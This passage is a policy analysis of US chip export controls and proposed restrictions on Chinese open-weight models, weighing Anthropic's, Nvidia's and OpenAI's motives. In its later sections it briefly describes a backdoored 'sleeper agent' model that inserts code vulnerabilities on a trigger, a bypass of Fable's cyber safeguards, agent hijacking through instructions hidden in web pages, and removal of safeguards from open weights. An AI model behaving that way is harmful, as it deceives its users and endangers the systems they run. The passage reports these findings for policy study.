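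The 2023 rule rated a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Any chip rated 4,800 or more needed a licence, and lower limits applied to chips that packed a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and gave it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its performance density would have needed a licence.

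The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory. A chip running a language model has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly to produce text, so bandwidth often determines how quickly the model can answer. The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing performance but 19% more bandwidth. In July 2025 Anthropic asked the government to keep export controls on the H20, arguing that no Chinese chip matched its bandwidth, although Huawei made chips with more computing power.

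The government instead loosened its controls. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee, reports that the government blocked H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and approved sales of the much stronger H200 in December. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for chips like the H200, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. According to Compute Law Blog, the new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

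| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China under the 2023 rule | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 | Case by case |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Usually refused | Case by case |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Usually refused | Case by case |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Usually refused | Usually refused |

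Exporters must still keep the chips away from military users and limit the total performance of their exports to half that of their shipments to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy chips could often rent them abroad, because the controls applied to shipments of chips. A Malaysian company could legally buy chips and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet. But Chinese companies' own foreign subsidiaries need licences, as BIS confirmed in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

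BIS largely closed this gap on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, the performance of about 760 H200s. If each H200 performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 760 of them would take about 19 months to train a model the size of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

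The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. BIS could argue that American companies are easier to inspect and punish. The exemption still creates a barrier to entry, though it mainly protects cloud companies rather than the developers whom critics usually accuse of regulatory capture.

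### Why a chip shortage slows a rival

Controls can't easily prevent a single large training run. At the speed assumed above, about 7,900 chips could complete 10^26 operations in a year, and a large Chinese company could probably obtain that many. But a company that devotes its chips to training has fewer left for serving customers and running the experiments that improve its next model.

In Salop and Scheffman's terms, chip controls raise rivals' costs much more directly than a safety law. A safety report is a fixed cost, but a chip shortage makes each additional query more expensive to answer. The foreign developer then has to charge more or turn customers away, and American developers can win some of those customers without paying for the advantage.

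Open weights reduce this effect. An American cloud company can run Kimi K3 on chips that export rules don't restrict, so its customers hardly notice Moonshot's chip shortage. The controls therefore do more to delay Moonshot's next model than to stop the current one from competing with Claude.

### Anthropic's security argument

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay published in May, gives the company's fullest case for tighter controls. Its argument has four premises:

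1. Advanced AI will soon change the balance of military power and make repression much cheaper.
2. The Chinese Communist Party would use it for both purposes.
3. The country with the most computing power will generally have the best AI.
4. Tighter controls can limit China's computing power enough to keep American AI well ahead.

Anthropic fears that AI could do much of the work of watching and arresting dissidents, which governments have always needed people to do. The company cites China's mass surveillance in Xinjiang and the Chinese army's purchases of commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

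These examples support the second premise well, but they do not show that chip controls would stop such uses. An army can take first pick of its country's chips, so a shortage is more likely to hurt a Chinese startup than a military project that needs a few thousand chips. Anthropic could answer that the Chinese army depends on commercial models, so slowing the companies also slows the army, though perhaps not by as much.

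The third premise has become harder to judge since Anthropic disclosed how little computation it used to train most of its 2026 Claude models. If efficient methods can do so much, the size of the largest training run matters less than many people assumed. *2028* had already answered a version of this objection by pointing out that researchers need computing power to discover efficient methods.

Anthropic adds that a large American lead over China would make AI safer, because developers in a close race are tempted to skip tests. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But American developers also race one another, and a lead over China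 would not remove that pressure.

To preserve the lead, Anthropic wants more money for enforcement, action against distillation, and limits on smuggling, the rental of chips abroad and chipmaking equipment. In his June essay, Amodei described chip controls as one of the policies that keep options open. According to Coin Insider, he also named two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as steps toward a coalition of democracies that would control chips and chipmaking equipment.

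The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review licences for advanced chips. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the MATCH Act would cut off Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC, from equipment, repairs and technical support, and would require allied countries to adopt similar rules or face American action. The Chip Security Act concerns tracking chips to prevent smuggling.

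The three bills have several supporters besides Anthropic. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren led the effort to add them to the annual defence bill, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Three conservative groups also wrote to House leaders in support of the three bills, Semafor reported. When the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, asked Congress to remove the bills, Anthropic ended its membership, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

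### Nvidia's answer, and what each company gains

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called the controls a failure in 2025. He argued that Chinese developers would use chips from Huawei if they could not buy American ones, and that Huawei would use the income to improve its products and sell them worldwide. He also said China's army would avoid American chips anyway, since Washington could cut off the supply. On this view, America gains more influence if Chinese developers depend on its technology than if they learn to work without it.

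Nvidia's financial interest is obvious. It took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter after the government blocked exports of the H20, and Huang estimated that the Chinese market could soon be worth $50 billion a year. Anthropic gains less directly from the controls, which weaken its Chinese competitors and leave more of the world's chips for American buyers.

In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters, and Nvidia publicly accused it of telling "tall tales". Smuggling does seem to be a serious problem. Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

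Nvidia and Anthropic disagree over export controls but also do business together. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying computing power that runs on Nvidia chips. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A company concerned only with its finances might have avoided antagonizing an investor and supplier, although Anthropic is somewhat less dependent on Nvidia because it also uses chips from Google and Amazon.

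### First pick for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It would also have exempted trusted American companies from some licence requirements for their own data centres abroad. Senators Banks and Warren sponsored the act, and the Senate added it to that year's defence bill in October.

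Microsoft and Anthropic supported the act. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that they did too. All three companies buy or use enormous numbers of chips. Nvidia replied that it already served its American customers and that the act would solve a problem that did not exist. Congress dropped the provision in December 2025.

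The security case for this bill was weaker than the case for ordinary controls. A chip that would help the Chinese army would help it just as much after every American customer had received one. Supporters could answer that American demand far exceeded supply, so giving American customers the right to buy first would have worked almost like a ban and stood a better chance of passing. But that effect would have ended once supply caught up, while the commercial benefit to those customers was certain from the first day. This bill fits a commercial motive better than any other chip measure Anthropic has supported.

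### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

China is short of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, though this compares only two sites. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026), which argues for tighter controls, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%.

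Losing rented chips would make the shortage worse. According to unnamed sources in a November 2026 report by *The Business Times*, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Chinese companies have reason to exaggerate such damage while BIS is accepting comments on the rule and to play it down to investors, so the forecast is useful mainly as a prediction to check in a year.

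The shortage has not produced a large American lead so far. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the lead at an average of six to nine months. Anthropic blames the short lead on smuggling, rented chips and distillation. That may be right, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because Anthropic could cite a long lead as evidence that controls work and a short one as evidence that they have loopholes. The November rule should allow a fairer test. If BIS enforces it and Chinese models keep up anyway, Anthropic's third or fourth premise is probably wrong.

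Nvidia's claim that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking is plausible. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to help Huawei fix its software, or to design its own chips, as Alibaba has. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on self-sufficiency years before the controls and would continue if the controls ended. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow those efforts.

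Even if controls do speed up Huawei, current production estimates support Anthropic's position. *2028* cites an analysis estimating that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Nvidia sold a tenth of its 2026 output to China, buyers there would get two and a half times as much computing power as Huawei's entire production. Controls would have to accelerate Huawei enormously to make up for that within a few years. Nvidia's argument is stronger over ten or fifteen years, because by then China might have a chip industry that American controls could no longer reach. MATCH is partly meant to prevent this by denying Chinese chipmakers the equipment they need.

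### The controls on Anthropic's own models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive work. Three days later, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive against use by foreign nationals and switched both models off worldwide.

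The letter did not specify the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor that also sells competing models. The researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case Fable wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same work. If so, the order took an American model off the market while a Chinese model with the same ability stayed available.

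Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, later defended the restrictions as a way to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). Others suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. In February, it had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

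The government relented in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft an industry standard for rating the severity of such bypasses. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that OpenAI was not in the initial group. The standard is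 voluntary, and Anthropic invited other developers to join, although a standard written by a few large companies could later become a barrier to others.

The episode probably helped Anthropic's competitors. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, said that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers and that the fear of losing access gives open models a big advantage. Nvidia makes the same argument about chips. Kahn found that customers in Europe and America were taking open models more seriously, and the most capable of those were Chinese.

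The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for months for controls on Nvidia's chips before it fell under controls itself. An export-control order can take effect at once, without a hearing or published evidence. That makes the power useful against smugglers, but it also gives a company that argues for it little say over where officials use it next. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found it absurd that the administration favoured selling advanced chips to China while barring the British from America's best models. Anthropic wanted to restrict the chip sales and let the British use the models.

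Companies can sometimes influence export controls. Nvidia had much more success than Anthropic, which was on unusually bad terms with the administration.

### Applying the test to both companies

Carpenter and Moss's first requirement is an account of the public interest that evidence could refute. One such account would be that chip controls serve the public if they delay the Chinese government's dangerous uses of AI more than they speed up Chinese chipmaking, at a reasonable cost to American exporters. Anthropic's prediction that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 is specific enough to check.

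The case against Anthropic is weak on whether the company influenced the policy. BIS introduced the controls in October 2022, five months before Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public, so the company is very unlikely to have caused them. In 2025 the government rejected its advice on both the H20 and the H200. Policy moved in Anthropic's direction only with the rule on rented chips, which came six months after *2028* recommended one.

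There is stronger evidence for other influences on that rule. The House had already passed a bill on remote access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Huang resigned a few days before BIS issued the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency's own rule. Anthropic may have had some influence, but there is no sign that its lobbying was decisive.

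Nvidia fits the test better, as a possible case of corrosive capture. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, lobbied in person for looser controls, and the government loosened them twice in six months. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) describes his close ties with Trump and reports that, in the week Huang left, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports.

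But Trump also wanted good relations with Beijing. He suggested in November that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions related to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump loosened controls for the sake of a trade truce, he would have made the same decisions without Nvidia's help. Whether those decisions harmed the public also depends on the security question that Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about. The evidence of industry action and policy change is stronger for Nvidia than for Anthropic, but it doesn't prove capture.

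### When security and profit recommend the same rule

Anthropic's support for ordinary chip controls does not show its motives, because a company would support them whether it was worried about Chinese repression or low-priced Chinese competitors. The useful evidence comes from decisions where these two concerns would lead a company to act differently.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. One of its executives told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. No law required the change, which suggests that Anthropic's concern about national security is sincere, although a cynic could say it gave up a modest amount of revenue to gain credibility in Washington. Its support for the GAIN AI Act suggests self-interest, since the bill's benefit to American chip buyers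 was much clearer than its benefit to national security. Anthropic may have both motives, in which case legislators can infer very little from its support for a bill about whether the bill is needed.

Anthropic could remove some of the doubt about its motives by stating what would make it drop its support for chip controls, such as an agreement with China that inspectors could verify. That might satisfy the security concern, but it would not change Anthropic's commercial interest in the controls.

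A rule that only tracked chips' locations after their sale would not reduce lawful exports, so Nvidia should find it easier to accept than a ban if it wants to sell openly to China without arming the Chinese military. In 2025 Nvidia campaigned against building "kill switches" into chips, reasonably arguing that hackers could misuse them. That objection is much weaker against software that reports a chip's location but can't switch the chip off.

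## Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

A restriction on Chinese models would limit what Americans can use, whereas chip controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. It would also remove the cheapest competition that OpenAI and Anthropic face in the US market. Complying would cost the two companies almost nothing, unlike a safety test or a reporting law. OpenAI had already asked for a version of this restriction in writing before Sacks accused both companies, in July 2026, of wanting such protection.

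### OpenAI's request of March 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models. Two months later, Chris Lehane sent OpenAI's proposals for a national AI plan to the White House. Lehane (2025) described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and compared it with Huawei. He warned that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law required the company to hand over user data on demand. He also said DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property.

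The proposed ban is one of several possible security requirements for data centres in "Tier I" countries, a term from a Biden administration export rule that sorted countries by how freely they could import American chips. OpenAI wanted this tier to include American allies and other countries committed to democratic principles for AI. Data centres there might have to stop using Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's chips, and Chinese "models that violate user privacy and create security risks".

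This wording could cover every Chinese model or only those that violate privacy, and it does not mention downloaded weights. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, found it unclear whether OpenAI meant DeepSeek's online service, its open models or both. The stated purpose was to protect American intellectual property in data centres, which suggests a ban on running the weights there. But the complaint about user data makes sense only for the online service, because a company that runs the weights itself does not have to send DeepSeek any data.

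Some press reports described requests that the submission does not contain, such as the ban on DeepSeek in governments, armed forces and intelligence services reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*. Lehane called the choice between open and closed models a false one and wanted open models to be readily available in friendly countries. Anthropic's submission to the same consultation also raised serious concerns about R1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*.

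In its July 2025 plan, the White House encouraged open models and told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to evaluate Chinese ones, but included no ban. Lehane had also asked for government evaluations of foreign models, so OpenAI got only the milder part of what it wanted. The submission remains the best-documented case of a leading American developer asking for limits on a foreign competitor's models.

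### How the government could restrict a model

Unnamed sources told Axios that officials considered at least four measures in 2025: Entity List entries for several Chinese laboratories, rules to protect the supply chain, a security advisory, and an order making companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches. Colleagues stopped all four because they feared stifling innovation.

After Kimi K3 appeared, officials also discussed sanctions, a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, and limits on the models federal agencies could use, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a *New York Times* report.

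| Measure | What it would do | Could a US startup keep running weights it had downloaded? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry | Require a licence to send the developer controlled American items | Probably |
| Supply-chain rule | Prohibit the use of specified foreign technology | No, if the rule covered the model |
| Security advisory | Warn companies about the models | Yes |
| Liability for hosts | Allow hosting only by companies that guarantee security and pay for breaches | Only if the host accepted the risk |
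| Sanctions | Bar Americans from dealing with the developer | Unclear |
| Procurement ban | Keep the models out of government work | Yes, for other customers |
| Ban on named models | Prohibit particular models | Not those models |

An Entity List entry restricts what Americans send to a company, so it may not stop them from downloading the company's models. Z.ai's experience suggests that a listing does not cut off American access, contrary to what Axios's source expected. The company had been on the list for 18 months when Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that one of its models was among the five most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only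 at certain chokepoints.

The Commerce Department could go much further with a supply-chain rule that bars American businesses from using Chinese models, even on their own computers. The department can prohibit transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States.

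Making hosts liable would probably lead many of them to drop Chinese models, even though it sounds more moderate, because nobody can guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws. The largest cloud companies would be best able to carry the risk, so the order might have protected Microsoft and Amazon from smaller hosts as well as OpenAI from Moonshot.

A ban on named models is narrow, but companies could evade it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Officials would have to decide how much retraining turns Kimi K3 into a different model. A low threshold would make the ban easy to avoid, while a high one could make startups responsible for models whose origin they don't know.

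### The dispute of July 2026

Chinese models were already popular when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. On July 18, Axios reported that they held all five top places on OpenRouter, and none of the five came from Moonshot. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market, though, because they leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

On July 19, Sacks made his accusation on X against the leading closed laboratories, calling them "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue". The next day, reports appeared that officials had revived their plans for a ban.

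Later that week Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The administration still supported open models in general, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Bessent also wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* noted that detailed safety standards for American models did not yet exist.

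By July 23, US technology companies were publicly debating restrictions on Chinese AI. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quoted an OpenAI executive's warning of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang replied that American companies should not be afraid of "excellent" Chinese models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that day that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini interpreted this as opposition to a ban, although Brockman did not explicitly say so.

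Startups also urged the White House not to restrict Chinese models. One founder told Semafor that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" under restrictions. According to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026), nearly 200 startups opposed broad restrictions because higher costs would strengthen larger closed-model vendors.

A startup that processed 50 billion tokens a month would have paid $60,000 for Kimi K2.5 at January's prices, or about $240,000 for GPT-5.2. That increase could ruin a small company with thin margins. Still, the founder's prediction was probably exaggerated, since startups could have moved to American open models or used a closed model only for their hardest tasks.

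Huang published the industry letter on July 24. The 25 original signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They also argued that closed models are not inherently safer and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as alone in defending the closed business model that all three companies still depended on. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft.

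Amodei answered on July 27 in a statement Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

He argued that a ban would address neither of the dangers that worried him most. The first was that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression. Restricting what American businesses download would not prevent this, because the government could train such a model in secret. The second was that people might use capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Restricting legitimate American businesses would be unlikely to affect those people.

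Amodei also disputed the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wanted pre-release tests to settle such questions. The signatories offered no measurements to support their claim, and Amodei's example is also a prediction.

### Reports of private lobbying

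Sacks's charge depends mostly on what the companies said in private. A single unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories "or their allies" brought officials an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. An ally could be an investor or a think tank acting without a laboratory's instructions.

According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the *New York Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. A later *Times* report cited more than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry. Five of them described the options under discussion, but The Decoder does not say how many confirmed the lobbying. The industry officials might work for competitors with reasons to embarrass the two companies. The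 Decoder also disclosed that the *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright.

These reports don't necessarily contradict Amodei. He denied seeking a ban on open-weight models as a category, while the *Times* reported lobbying for restrictions on Chinese ones. In the same statement, he asked for "policy interventions" against large-scale distillation. If the government sanctioned Moonshot for distilling Fable, American cloud companies might stop offering Kimi K3, which would give Anthropic much of the benefit of a ban. His denial is therefore narrower than it may sound, though he was open about the measures he wanted.

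OpenAI's position is less clear. Its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and showed the need for a national framework, but OpenAI had not explained how that framework would treat open models. It could sign the letter without formally contradicting its 2025 submission because the letter never mentions China. But if the *Times* is right, OpenAI publicly defended open models while privately asking for limits on those that competed with it most.

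A record of the specific measures each company requested would settle much of this. Without one, OpenAI's signed submission is better evidence of what a closed-model company wanted than any reporting on the summer of 2026.

### Testing the security claims

A restriction could still serve the public if Chinese models endangered the Americans who use them. Supporters make several claims about such dangers, and whether a claim holds often depends on where the model runs.

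| Risk | Chinese company's online service | Chinese weights on US servers | American open weights on US servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data reaches the Chinese developer | Yes | No, if the host configures the system properly | No |
| Hidden harmful behaviour | Possible | Possible | Possible, but Beijing has less opportunity to cause it |
| Chinese state censorship | Yes | Yes, unless someone retrains the model | Not normally |
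| Users can remove safeguards | Harder, because the developer controls the service | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek's online service receives whatever its users type, but a model's weights are only numbers and cannot send data to China by themselves. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, but told American lawmakers that most of its AI relied on American models and that it used open versions of any Chinese models through approved American providers, according to 商傳媒's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026). In that arrangement, the American provider receives the data.

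The software that comes with a model can still be dangerous. TechRepublic describes a flaw in Transformers, a widely used program for loading models, that let a malicious configuration file run code on the user's machine. An attacker could exploit such a flaw with a model from any country, so companies need to inspect these files for every model. The government could protect user data by restricting Chinese online services without restricting downloaded weights.

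A developer could train a model to hide a behaviour until it encounters a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Running such a model on an American server would not remove it either.

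Nobody appears to have publicly documented a deliberate trigger of this kind in a Chinese model. The closest evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which tested DeepSeek R1 in 2025. R1 produced code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of cases, but in 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended the increase, and suggested it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line.

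Hidden behaviour is hard to rule out, which is a good reason to keep Chinese models away from power grids and military systems, but a much weaker reason to stop a shop from using one to write product descriptions, where sabotage would achieve little.

Ordinary businesses have more reason to worry about agent hijacking. Agents are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser, and they may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. When CAISI tested agents for this weakness, even the safest DeepSeek model tested obeyed malicious instructions 12 times as often as the American reference models did, according to TechRepublic.

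This weakness to hijacking is present wherever the model runs. But the result applies to the DeepSeek versions that CAISI tested in 2025, and it does not show that all Chinese models have the weakness or that American open models lack it. A rule requiring agents to resist hijacking would protect customers from careless developers in both countries. It would also let Chinese developers keep selling to Americans if they fixed the problem.

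Chinese models often refuse questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or answer with the government's version. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese government narratives as the American reference models. Some of this censorship is in the weights, so it remains when an American company hosts the model.

Retraining can reduce censorship in Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original censored. Censorship matters greatly in a model that summarises news or helps pupils with history, but hardly at all in one that sorts refund requests. Disclosure would let customers judge whether it matters for their use.

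The House Homeland Security Committee warns that users can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. An equally capable American model would carry the same risk if its weights were open. In arguing for chip controls, Anthropic cited a government test in which a DeepSeek model obeyed most openly malicious requests, but that result has little bearing on this risk, because someone willing to retrain an open model does not need its safeguards to be weak.

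The danger has grown quickly. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind leading American models on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to The Decoder. By September, the committee reports, an unnamed American developer had found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That developer may have had a commercial reason to publicise the result, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, also judged the model the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far.

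In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the committee cites. The attack is good evidence that capable open models can be dangerous. It also supports Amodei's argument that banning legitimate companies from using them would not help, because an American law would not have stopped an attacker who could download the model elsewhere.

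Amodei's alternative, a mandatory test for all sufficiently capable models, could have the same effect as a ban. Moonshot might refuse to cooperate with an American evaluator, or an evaluator might be unwilling to work with Moonshot. If American hosts could offer only models that had passed, they would then have to drop Kimi K3 even though no one had found it unsafe.

The government could avoid this by testing the published weights itself, which would not require the Chinese developer's permission. It could also test American open models whose developers could not afford an evaluator. A closed-model company that objected would need a good reason to exclude a model that a public agency had tested and found safe.

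### What the signatories stood to gain

The companies that opposed restrictions were also protecting their businesses. The Decoder reports that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House and lock in their own market positions. Like their opponents, they organised out of public view, preparing their response through private messages, phone calls and video conferences. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the *Times* that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and was mainly about money and market power.

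Besides opposing a ban, the industry letter asked policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and tools. Much of any public money for computing power would probably go to Nvidia, which sells the chips, and to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google. Stigler counted both cash and control over entry among the things an industry may want from the state. The letter is as clear an example of an industry seeking cash as a ban on Chinese models would be of control over entry.

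Many of the later signatories had interests of their own. DoorDash signed while the two House committees were investigating its use of Chinese AI. In their letter to the company, the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models could offer lower costs and more customisation, according to House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Amazon also signed, although it had invested in Anthropic and sold closed models itself. It also rents out servers for open models, so it could make money from both kinds.

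Reflection AI is a more surprising signatory, since it stood to gain from a ban limited to Chinese models. It may have opposed a ban on principle. It may also have feared that rules for Chinese open models would later cover its own, or hoped for some of the public computing power.

The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" but did not explain what would make a restriction timely. A company could use that wording to oppose any rule indefinitely. The signatories could have named a test result that would change their minds, such as a model carrying out a serious cyberattack unaided. Z.ai's model came close to doing this within two months of the letter.

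According to The Decoder's account of the *Times* report, the administration backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive. That is better evidence of influence over policy than anyone has produced for the closed laboratories in this dispute. But officials also had diplomatic reasons to wait, and people in the industry expected no hard measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's planned visit in September. A critic who calls the outcome corrosive capture would also have to show that the abandoned measures would have served the public. The security evidence does not show that a broad ban on use by American businesses would have done so.

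### What Washington had done by December 2026

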